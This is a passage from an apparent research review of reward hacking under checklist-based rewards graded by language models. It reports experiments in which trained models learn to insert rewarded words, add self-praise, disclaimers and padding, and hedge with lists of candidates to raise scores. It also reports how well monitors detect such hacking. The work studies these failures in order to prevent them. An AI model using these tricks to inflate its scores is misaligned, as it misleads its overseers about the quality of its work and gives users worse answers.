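Because the system logs the two parts separately, the researchers can see when the reward and the clean score diverge. The clean score is still a language model's estimate. Two of the researchers marked a sample of answers themselves, and their marks differed from the clean score by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

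They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a threshold. Since any threshold is arbitrary, they tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The last column below gives each model's final score on a test of the skill it was training for, either IFBench for general instructions or HealthBench for health questions.

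| Training questions | Rewarded feature | Hacking begins at step | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| General instructions | Set format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

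The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. It is the odds that a good answer (one with a clean score above 0.5) has the feature, divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. At a ratio of 1, the feature is equally common in both. Self-praise had a ratio just over 0.5, so it tended to appear in poor answers. Ordinary training therefore discouraged it, and the model took more than 450 steps to learn that it raised the reward. The features that appeared about as often in good answers as in poor ones took hold within about 120 steps. The ratio doesn't fully predict the order, since the feature with the highest ratio was the third to take hold.

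A larger bonus made hacking start earlier, but by less than one might expect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start from step 133 to step 70 for particular words in health answers, and only from step 316 to step 262 for the set format. Hacking also spread more slowly for the format than for the other features, probably because the format is hard to write. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. They suspect that the two combinations with no hacking involved features so rare in that kind of answer that the model seldom produced them by chance.

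Models that learned to hack lost some of the skill that training was meant to build. Training with no bonus raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. All three models that hacked on general instructions ended below the untrained model. On health questions, the models that learned particular words or blessing phrases kept part of the gain, but the one that learned self-praise fell well below its starting point. This damage may not show up at all on a general chat benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising model trained on general instructions scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model, even though its IFBench score had fallen by 8 points.

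The runs that rewarded particular words are the closest to echoing. On general instructions, the model began to work "empower" and related words into its answers. On health questions, it added closing lines inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more. Nobody told the model which words were rewarded, so these runs show that a model can find such words by trial and error and insert them whether or not they help. They are not evidence that ordinary judges reward vocabulary, because the researchers deliberately added a bonus for these words, equal to half a perfect checklist score every time.

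Wang and colleagues also tested whether someone without the clean score could have noticed the hacking. They gave a language-model agent the training logs, with the questions, answers, checklists and overall rewards, and asked it to find when hacking began. The agent's best version was within 16 steps of the actual start in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, where the format had spread gradually. A simpler monitor, which looked at a few answers from each of sixteen training steps and judged each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Many of these tricks look harmless in a single answer, and a reader has to compare early and late answers to see that a closing line has become universal.

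### Direct tests of echoing

No published experiment appears to have tested echoing directly on long research reports. Such a test would add sentences that use a checklist's vocabulary but make none of its claims, then rescore the report. The closest studies together suggest that crude echoing seldom gets undeserved credit from recent judges, while naming the right specific thing often does.

The closest test with a checklist reward is the editing experiment from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, described earlier. It used clinical answers written without search, and found that naming a concrete item raised the reward but naming only the topic did not. A report that mentions "aeroelastic flutter" in passing may therefore gain much more than one that mentions "aerodynamic factors", even if neither explains anything.

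Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scoring system for students' short written answers about workplace and study situations. The system uses GPT-5-series models to pick out features of an answer and a statistical model to turn these into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers took 545 answers, averaging 54 words, and added different kinds of text to each:

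- A sentence naming the skill that the question was meant to assess, such as collaboration, changed the average score from 3.11 to 3.09.
- A retelling of the situation in the question changed it to 3.12, although the answers grew by 77%.
- A stock sentence promising a respectful and non-judgmental approach raised it to 3.28.
- A second copy of the whole answer lowered it to 2.82.

Only the last two changes were larger than chance would explain. The sentence naming the skill was a pure echo, and it did not raise the score. It was also clumsy, because it described the test instead of appearing to answer it. The stock sentence, which raised the score by about a sixth of a point, is closer to what a trained model might learn to write, because it sounds like something a collaborative person would say.

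Older judges were easier to fool. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models how relevant short passages were to a search query, with no checklist. Some passages consisted of 100 random words with the query inserted at a random position. Given a basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. Other prompts reduced the problem, and GPT-4o made this mistake much less often. When Alaofi and colleagues inserted the query into real but irrelevant passages, the models made more mistakes, although GPT-4 usually gave these passages only the lowest grade of relevance. The second result is more worrying for echoing, because a fluent research report resembles the real passages more than the random words.

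*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026), the one study that used long cited reports, tested something slightly different. Its research system guesses which facts a reader will want, finds source sentences that supply them, and assembles these into a report. A judge then checked how many required facts each report contained and whether its citations supported it. People had written the required facts for 19 requests without help from a language model. When the researchers gave the system those facts instead of letting it guess, the share it covered rose by 44–59%. When they also used the judge's own prompts to discard sentences that would fail, the system scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure.

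The sentences did contain the facts, so they were not empty echoes. The result shows how much a system gains from knowing the checklist, as the medical model did when it saw the criteria and its score rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Yet when Dietz and colleagues compared one of the near-perfect reports with an ordinary one on the same topic, they could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. One pair of reports proves little, but in this case people did not clearly see the advantage that the judge's score implied.

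Some evidence also suggests that training can discourage echoing. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes training a model on checklists built from stronger models' answers. Fewer than 2% of the trained model's answers scored well through keyword stuffing or formatting tricks without being correct, and most of these came early in training. Every checklist included at least one heavily weighted criterion for a correct final answer, which limited how much keywords could raise the score. This protection suits questions with a single answer to check more than it suits research reports, such as one on why a bridge fell, where no final line shows whether the rest is right.

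*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed one feature at a time, as a good test of echoing must. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes a broader attack, in which a model rewrites a flawed answer to match the scoring criteria while keeping its errors. The rewrite adds trivial facts, hedges, filler and academic synonyms at the same time, so one could not tell from even a large gain in score how much the echoed wording contributed.

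Finally, echoing can succeed even with an accurate judge if the criterion requires only a mention. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) includes instructions for writing deliberately bad criteria, and one kind rewards "mentioning a term rather than being correct about it". Some real criteria come close to this, such as one that requires an answer to discuss the treatment options for a disease. Criteria of this sort carried only 3.3% of the weight in the checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues sorted. Criteria that require a specific assertion carried 49.4%, and an accurate judge would give an echo no credit for those.

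## Training experiments: an accurate judge with an incomplete checklist

An accurate judge gives no credit for most echoes and half-answers, but it still scores only what is on the checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested whether the medical model they had trained with their strong judge gave better answers overall. The trained model answered 500 questions without search, and their three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) compared its answers with the original model's, both with and without the checklist.

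### The same judges, with and without the checklist

With the checklist, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Those are the headline figures. The researchers also cross-tabulated the majority verdicts for the 432 questions on which neither comparison ended in a tie:

| | Original better without the checklist | Trained better without the checklist |
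|---|---|---|
| Original better with the checklist | 51 | 8 |
| Trained better with the checklist | 304 | 69 |

These counts give slightly different shares, 86.3% and 82.2%, probably because they leave out the ties. On 304 questions, or 70%, the judges favoured the trained model when they had the checklist and the original model when they didn't. The opposite happened on only eight questions. Since the same three models gave both sets of verdicts, differences in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

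Without the checklist, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. These are averages over the three judges:

| Quality | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

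All three judges rated the answers higher only on completeness, the quality closest to what a checklist measures, and lower on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. Their overall ratings also fell, but by different amounts, with a drop of 0.74 from Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.39 from Gemini 3 Pro.

A stronger training judge made the overall rating fall less. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. Even the best of the four models, the science model trained with the strong judge, won only 37.6% of checklist-free comparisons with the original model.

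Ryu and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same starting model, medical questions and checklist-free instructions, but a different training judge. GPT-5.4 preferred their trained medical model to the original only 3.1% of the time. In science the figure was 38.6%, close to the earlier result.

The medical result is extreme partly because the answers had become very long. They averaged 9,195 characters, about the most the 2,000-token limit allows, so many must have run until they were cut off. Little in the checklist reward discouraged length or repetition. When one user asked whether allergies cause coughing, the trained model answered, signed off with "Stay well!", added a note, signed off again and started a more detailed version. The printed answer recommends the same three antihistamines four times before it breaks off.

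### Where the extra points came from

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to the heavy weight on presence criteria described earlier. They also measured how often each model met each type of criterion. The last column below shows how much each type added to the total score, calculated as its weight times the change.

| What the criterion checks | Weight | Original meets | Trained meets | Points added |
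|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +6.2 |
| Lists several items, such as symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +3.2 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +2.9 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +0.8 |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +0.6 |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +0.1 |
| Avoids some specific fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

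Overall, satisfaction of presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Ryu and colleagues found similar changes, with a rise of 15.0 percentage points for presence criteria and a fall of 3.2 for absence criteria.

Nearly half of the gain came from stating more of the specific facts that the checklists asked for. Readers presumably want many of those facts, so part of the gain probably reflects more useful answers. The gain from disclaimers looks more like a trick, because they carry 8.4% of the weight but supplied more than a fifth of the gain, and a model can add advice to see a doctor to almost any medical answer. The model's answers also contained more of the specific faults that the checklists prohibit, which lowered its score by about a third of a point out of 100.

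The fall in absence satisfaction is too small to explain the drop of 2.91 in conciseness. Most of these checklists have no criterion that a rambling answer would fail, so most of the damage was to qualities the checklists didn't cover.

### More claims and more errors

The trained model's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To see how length and errors changed with the checklist score, Mahmoud and colleagues took answers from eight points in training, had a language model extract the factual claims, and counted how many were wrong.

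Simply pooling all the answers would mislead, because hard questions produce both low scores and many errors. Suppose that over three checkpoints a model meets 50%, 60% and 70% of the criteria on an easy question, with one, two and three false claims. On a hard question it meets 10%, 20% and 30%, with four, five and six false claims. Pooled together, higher scores go with fewer errors, although on each question the errors rose along with the score. The researchers removed this effect by subtracting each question's own average:

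adjusted value = value at this checkpoint − average for this question over all checkpoints

They then correlated the adjusted values, using 500 questions for length and 200 for claims.

| Correlation with | Presence criteria met | Absence criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.525 | −0.005 |
| Total claims | +0.439 | +0.004 |
| Incorrect claims | +0.204 | −0.078 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.008 | −0.122 |

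As the model met more presence criteria on a question, its answer tended to get longer and to contain more claims, including more false ones. The share of claims that were false was not linked to the number of criteria met, so the answers contain more errors because they contain more claims, and each claim is about as reliable as before. The correlation between criteria met and number of false claims is also fairly weak, at 0.204, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in false claims.

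This helps explain the lower rating for factual correctness, because the rating scale counts errors: 7 for none, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with ten claims has one error and scores about 5, while an answer with thirty has three and scores about 3. The count is arguably the right measure for a patient, who could act on any of the false claims. The error rate matters more to someone deciding how far to trust a given sentence, and these correlations give no sign that it got worse.

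Subtracting each question's average doesn't remove the effect of time. Presence satisfaction and length both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. A stricter analysis would also subtract each checkpoint's average and test whether the questions whose answers grew most were also those whose scores rose most. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their results as correlational.

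### A weaker version on HealthBench

The researchers repeated the analysis on HealthBench with the same model, so only the questions and checklists changed.

| | RubricHub medical questions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on presence criteria | 90.2% | 76.1% |
| Weight on absence criteria | 8.6% | 22.5% |
| Presence criteria met | 27.6% → 42.5% | 40.6% → 49.3% |
| Absence criteria met | 51.6% → 49.6% | 71.2% → 70.9% |
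| Length in characters | 2,086 → 5,778 | 2,067 → 3,444 |
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |
| Original preferred without the checklist | 82.2% | 56.7% |

(The last row uses majority verdicts and leaves out ties.) The changes are mostly in the same direction but much smaller, and without the checklist the judges split almost evenly. The correlations with presence satisfaction also shrank, to +0.166 for total claims and +0.071 for incorrect claims.

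Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced checklists, but that balance can't explain most of the table. The model never trained on HealthBench's checklists, and the checklist-free judges rated answers without them, so the checklists can't have made the answers shorter or the ratings better. More likely, HealthBench's questions prompted less rambling. Testing whether balanced checklists prevent the damage would require training a model on them.

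### Would other judges agree?

The evidence that the trained model got worse consists of ratings by language models, whose instructions favoured shorter answers. The prompt required the judges to count false claims and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it also fairly describes how the two models differ, so the prompt partly determined the result in advance.

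The judges probably weren't already biased against length, since language models used as judges more often favour longer text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer of two article summaries in about 74% of decided pairs, though the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the five models it tested favoured longer answers and that one, Claude Sonnet 4, preferred concise ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found almost no length bias in either direction on a chat benchmark, though it warns against assuming the same elsewhere.

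Another prompt would be a better check. Ryu and colleagues did try a second one, but they reported results only for models trained with other rewards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used its own instructions, which asked whether an answer addressed the question, suited the person asking, was accurate and avoided needless length, in that order of importance. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times in each of four fields, again without search, and had two judges compare the results with the untrained model. These are the shares of decided comparisons in which the judge preferred the untrained model, averaged over the three runs:

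| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| General dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, the reversal still appears with a new prompt, model and pair of judges, and in repeated training runs, which Mahmoud and colleagues could not afford. The same study also scored the medical answers against separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were never used in training. The score on ordinary HealthBench checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0, with a fall in all three runs.

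This doesn't isolate the checklist's effect as cleanly as Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison does, because the training judge may have been lenient. On 27.5% of the physicians' criteria before training, and on 44% to 46% afterwards, a judge from the same family passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed.

Results outside medicine are mixed. Both judges almost always preferred the trained model's writing, so checklist rewards don't make every kind of text worse. But the judges flatly disagreed on science, the most relevant field here because its comparisons used ResearchQA, whose scholarly questions are closer to what people ask a deep research agent. When Ryu and colleagues tested their own science model on ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 agreed with GPT-5.6-luna. Coverage rose from 48.3% to 64.4%, but GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model in only 16.1% of comparisons.

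DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the padding in the science answers it preferred. When it marked qualities separately, it passed at most 1% of the trained model's answers for avoiding redundancy, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. It evidently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the extra length, and the two GPT models did not. Readers of research reports could reasonably disagree too, since a specialist checking for gaps may want the longer answer, while someone with ten minutes to make a decision probably doesn't.

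None of these comparisons used human readers. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) did use them in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, and got the opposite result. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans, using checklists that a language model had extracted from published papers. Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing the trained model's plans with the original model's, and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals.

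Their reward differed from the usual one in two ways that could affect padding. The model lost reward if its plan exceeded a strict length limit, which the researchers had added after early plans grew much longer. A criterion also counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws, so including the required content wasn't enough. We can't tell from the experts' verdict which of these differences mattered, or whether the experts would have rejected plans from a model trained without them, but it does show that a checklist reward can produce text that people prefer.

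### Changing only the weights

If the imbalance between presence and absence criteria causes the damage, then giving absence criteria more weight should reduce it. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed testing this next. Ryu and colleagues have since done so, using a language model to raise the weights of the absence criteria without changing the text of the checklists.

| | Usual weights | More weight on absence |
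|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the original, medical questions | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Preferred to the original, HealthBench | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| Length in characters, medical questions | 9,195 | 9,106 |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried a broader reweighting over three training runs. It tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and turned criteria that rewarded needless tests into penalties. The new weights made almost no difference to the score on the physicians' criteria, which was 25.3, compared with 26.0 under the usual weights.

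These results are evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that the checklist has the right criteria but gives them too little weight. They fit better with the idea that the needed criteria are missing. Reweighting can't penalise repetition if no criterion mentions it. It also doesn't help when every answer in a GRPO group fails the same broad criterion, such as one requiring no errors, because that criterion then has no effect on the answers' relative scores.

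Neither trial rules out an effect of weight, since each tested only one new set of weights. A more informative experiment would keep the criteria fixed, give absence criteria, say, 10%, 25% or 50% of the total weight, and train several models at each level. If false claims and length fell steadily as that share rose, weight would be part of the cause. If they stayed flat even at 50%, developers would have little reason to keep adjusting weights and more reason to change the criteria themselves.

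## Lists of hedged candidates, and checks for contradiction

A list of hedged candidates lets a report meet a criterion without answering the question. Suppose a user asks which of five suppliers made the valve that caused a factory fire. Only one can be right, but the agent's sources make all five equally likely. The checklist has the criterion "States that supplier C made the valve".

A report that commits to one supplier meets this criterion a fifth of the time. A report that writes "the valve may have come from A, B, C, D or E" meets it every time, unless the judge requires a commitment. The expected score depends on the scoring rule:

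| Scoring rule | Names one | Names two | Names all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit if the right name appears | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Credit divided by the number of names | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Credit only for a single name | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Here F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is the share of the listed names that are right and R is the share of the right names that are listed. It is a standard way to discourage overlong lists, but when only one answer is right, listing all five still scores higher than guessing. Only the last of these rules scores the full list lower than a guess.

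The incentive to list every candidate is strongest when the agent knows least about which one is correct. If the sources made supplier C 80% likely, committing to C would score 0.80 under the first rule, and listing the other four would add only 0.20. A criterion that penalizes factual errors does little to discourage these lists, because "may have come from A" isn't false.

### When a list is the honest answer

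If the sources can't distinguish between the five suppliers, the right answer is that nobody knows, and a rule that requires one name rewards bluffing. A useful report would include the evidence for each supplier, how likely each one is, and what would settle the question, all of which a bare list leaves out.

A model can also learn to add reasons and percentages for show, so checking that they are present isn't enough. The grader also has to check whether the evidence is as divided as the report suggests, which requires access to the sources or a reference answer that records how settled the question is. The *DR Tulu* judge, which sees none of the cited pages, could not distinguish a list that reflects divided evidence from one that just avoids choosing an answer.

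If the report gives probabilities and the grader knows the answer, a quadratic scoring rule can separate the two:

score = 1 − sum over candidates of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the right candidate and 0 for the others. When the five suppliers are equally likely, giving each 20% scores 0.2, while naming one with certainty scores −0.6 on average. If the evidence made C 80% likely, a report that gave C 80% and the others 5% each would average 0.65, while one that gave each supplier 20% would still score 0.2. The rule needs a known outcome, so it can't score a dispute that remains open.

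### Medical models rewarded for lists

The closest training evidence comes from short answers to medical exam questions, written without search. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) converted multiple-choice questions into open ones and trained several small models with GRPO-style rewards for correct answers. They wanted models to produce ranked lists, because doctors normally consider several diagnoses and a single wrong suggestion can mislead them.

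They trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to give a single answer, with full credit if the reference answer appeared anywhere inside it. The model learned to list without being asked, often putting several answers in the space meant for one. A judge instructed to penalise this marked 25.2% of the trained model's answers correct, compared with 43.2% for the untrained model.

The researchers tried two basic rewards for models that were supposed to write lists. The first gave 1 if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the list. The second gave 1 divided by the position of the first correct item, so a correct answer in third place earned a third of a point. Adding items at the end never lowered either reward.

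Under the first reward, four of the six starting models went on to write lists averaging more than 700 items. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a penalty for the number of items, L:

penalty factor = max(0, 1 − λ × (L − 1))

With λ at 0.3, a correct list keeps its full reward if it has one item, 70% if it has two, and nothing if it has five. They tested the penalty on four models. Each cell below gives the figure for the untrained model, then for the model trained with the first reward, then for the model trained with that reward and the penalty.

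| Starting model | Items per list | List contains the answer (%) | Correct when asked for one answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.1 → 808 → 1.4 | 38.7 → 59.8 → 26.7 | 35.7 → 39.3 → 30.1 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 3.1 → 831 → 1.4 | 28.6 → 57.0 → 26.9 | 31.0 → 41.4 → 41.8 |
| m1 7B | 13.4 → 773 → 1.2 | 50.0 → 66.3 → 33.2 | 39.0 → 43.9 → 43.5 |
| AlphaMed 7B | 2.6 → 4.8 → 1.3 | 19.3 → 57.3 → 33.6 | 9.5 → 25.4 → 38.6 |

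Without the penalty, list accuracy rose by 16 to 38 points, but single-answer accuracy rose by only 4 to 16 points. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from giving more answers rather than from better medical knowledge.

The 800-item lists contained fewer than 800 different diagnoses. Correct answers appeared at an average position between four and nine, and the researchers suspect that the models repeated items and became less likely to stop. Training can also shorten lists. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the untrained Qwen2.5 7B averaged 186 items, and training with the first reward reduced the average to about six. The same model trained with the position reward is a better example of hedging, because its lists averaged 17 items and were varied.

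The penalty shortened every list, but it also removed useful alternatives. Three of the four models ended with lower list accuracy than before training. The loss of extra guesses doesn't fully explain the drop, because all four models did better when asked for a single answer than when asked for a list, even though their lists now held little more than one item.

A milder penalty kept more of the benefit. Under the position reward, suppose the model's best candidate has probability p₁ and its second-best has p₂. Adding the second raises the expected reward only if

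p₂ ÷ p₁ > 2λ ÷ (1 − λ)

With λ at 0.1, the second candidate must be at least 22% as likely as the first. With λ at 0.3 it must be 86% as likely, and above a third no second candidate is worth adding. The results for Qwen2.5 7B fit this well. Its lists averaged 4.7 items without a penalty, 1.5 with λ at 0.1, 1.2 at 0.3 and almost exactly one from 0.5 upwards. List accuracy fell from 55.0% to 36.0% with the mildest penalty and to about 27% with the strongest. Single-answer accuracy rose from 34.6% to between 46% and 48%.

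How large such a penalty should be depends on how often a question has more than one good answer. Taveekitworachai and colleagues rescored one model's lists on 1,149 exam questions for which experts had supplied all the valid answers. They found that 43 lists, about 4% of the total, had been counted as wrong but contained a valid answer. These questions were written to have a single best answer, so research questions probably have several defensible answers more often.

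### Search agents and the number of answers

Agents that search the web also hedge. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, tested agents from late 2025 on 900 questions with fixed sets of correct answers. They describe hedging as giving many low-confidence answers, and count it when an answer contains every correct item plus some wrong ones. One of their examples is the answer "Brazil and Italy" to a question about who won the 1994 World Cup. They count this as a failure when the question has a single correct answer.

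Depending on the system, 2% to 12% of answers had all the correct items plus some wrong ones. The weaker systems had low rates partly because they seldom found all the correct items. Among answers that did, the share with wrong items added ranged from 10% for GPT-5 to 21% for o3 Deep Research. Some of these wrong items probably came from plain mistakes, such as forgetting a condition in the question, and the test can't show whether training caused them.

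*DRBench* (2025), a test of reports on business questions, limits an agent to five more findings than the reference answer contains. In early trials without this limit, several agents recovered nearly 100% of the required findings by extracting whole documents. The limit prevents that, but an agent could still list five suppliers without exceeding it.

In *GRASP*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter agent to search a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs and give short answers, marked with answer tags. If the agent marks several answers in one attempt, only the last counts. If it uses more than ten opening or closing tags, its accuracy reward can't exceed 0.25, however good the last answer is. They added this cap to stop the agent from trying many candidates, but they report no training run without it, so its effect is unknown.

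Neither rule stops the agent from putting five candidates inside one pair of tags. The accuracy reward is F1 over words, so if the five names are equally long and share no words, listing them all earns 0.33, as in the table above, compared with 0.20 for guessing one.

A long report has no answer tags, but developers could require a short conclusion and apply single-answer criteria only to it. Naming supplier C in passing on page nine would then earn nothing, and background sections could discuss all five suppliers freely.

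### How a contradiction check works

A contradiction check looks for incompatible claims anywhere in the report. Suppose page two says that C made the valve and page eight says that D did. An ordinary judge may find the sentence about C and give full credit. A check would add these steps:

1. Extract the report's claims, keeping qualifiers such as "may" and attributions such as "according to the insurer".
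2. Compare the claims with one another. A report with 200 claims has 19,900 pairs, so it is cheaper to have a judge look for conflicts in the whole text at once.
3. Compare the claims with the criterion, to see whether any of them contradicts the required answer.
4. Withhold credit for the criterion, or subtract points for each contradiction.

*TVIR* (2026), which tests agents that write illustrated research reports, includes published instructions for the second step. Its judge counts distinct factual or logical contradictions within a report. It does not check whether claims are true, so a report that consistently names the wrong supplier would pass this check.

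For the third and fourth steps, *Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for marking a search agent's answers. The judge labels each required fact "full" (1 point), "partial" (0.5) or "none" (0). "Partial" means the main statement is there but lacks an important qualifier, and "none" means the fact is absent or contradicted. The report that names both C and D would therefore score 0.

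But "the valve may have come from A, B, C, D or E" neither omits C nor contradicts it. If the judge marked this answer as partial, it would score 0.5, more than the 0.20 expected from a guess. The judge would need instructions to give no credit for a list of incompatible candidates unless one is chosen in the report or the question is left open in the reference answer.

Withholding credit gives a contradictory report the same score as one that leaves the topic out. Subtracting points also discourages guessing. If naming the right supplier earns w points and naming a wrong one loses v, a random guess among five suppliers has an expected score of 0.2w − 0.8v. This is negative when v is more than a quarter of w, so the agent then scores better by admitting that it doesn't know.

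"Avoid" items, a form of absence criterion, are one way to subtract points. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a prototype tool in which experts sort information into "must have", "should have" and "avoid", which covers content that is wrong, off-topic or otherwise unwanted. Suppose the right supplier earns 5 points and each of the other four has an avoid item worth −2. Listing all five then scores −3, naming one at random averages −0.6, and saying that the evidence doesn't settle the question scores 0.

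An avoid item that penalises any mention of supplier D would also penalise a report that explains why D can't be responsible. One that penalises only a firm claim that D is responsible would miss "may have come from D". Dietz's tool lets experts isolate a single item and inspect the passages the judge matched to it, which should help them find these mistakes. She does not test avoid items in training. They can also cover only the wrong answers that somebody thought to list.

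Averaging the results over claims creates another loophole. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) compares each claim in a short medical answer with retrieved evidence. A supported claim scores +1, an unverified one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5, each multiplied by the checker's confidence. The average then adjusts the reward:

reward = correctness × (1 + average claim score) + format penalty

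A correct answer in the right format might contain three supported claims and one contradicted claim, all at full confidence. Its average would be 0.375 and its reward 1.375. Six more supported claims, however trivial, would raise the reward to 1.75 without correcting the error, so this scoring would reward padding in a long report.

### Missed conflicts and false alarms

Judges differ greatly in how well they notice contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the positions of fictional places, and asked them either to work out a relation or to point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o noticed the problem in 15% of cases and o4-mini in 99%. These are older models, and the toy task puts all the statements close together. It doesn't measure how often a judge would miss a conflict between page two and page eight of a report,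 which is presumably harder to notice.

A more sensitive detector can raise too many false alarms. *LegalWiz* (2025) tested ways to find contradictions within legal documents. One detector used natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. This detector found 81.6% of the contradictions, but only 37.3% of its alarms were correct. False alarms add up when a detector compares every pair of claims in a long report. A report with 200 consistent claims has 19,900 pairs, so a detector that wrongly flagged only one pair in a thousand would still raise about 20 false alarms.

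Contradiction checks are especially likely to wrongly flag fair accounts of disputed evidence. "The insurer blames C, but the fire service blames D" is consistent, but a check that drops the attributions and reduces it to "C made the valve" and "D made the valve" will flag a contradiction. *TVIR* instructs its judge to count only conflicts that would remain if all citation markers were removed. This excludes muddled references, but it could make a report look inconsistent if it attributes two conflicting estimates only through footnotes. An agent penalised for this might learn to report only one side.

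*StepGap* (2026) treats conflicts differently, in a system that answers questions by combining several facts. When its checker detects a contradiction at some step, the agent gets a reward of 0.05, plus a further reward that depends on whether it makes the prescribed repair. A step without problems earns 0.20, so the agent has no reason to invent contradictions. A similar rule for reports could give credit for disclosing a conflict and explaining which source is stronger, though some conflicts cannot be repaired.

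### What happens when models train against a contradiction check

Contradiction checks have been proposed as a training reward for long research reports, but nobody seems to have published a trial. The nearest trial used biographies and chat answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on ordinary user requests. The models answered from memory, and a larger model compared each answer with passages from web pages collected in advance. The reward was 0 if the larger model found any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

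The 8-billion-parameter model learned to leave out claims it was likely to get wrong. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so false or unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was almost unchanged, going from 54.7% to 53.9%. The researchers stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which helped limit the loss of general ability.

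On short factual questions, the model also learned to respond with "I don't know". It did so on 55% of questions in PopQA, a trivia test, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so training had not erased the facts.

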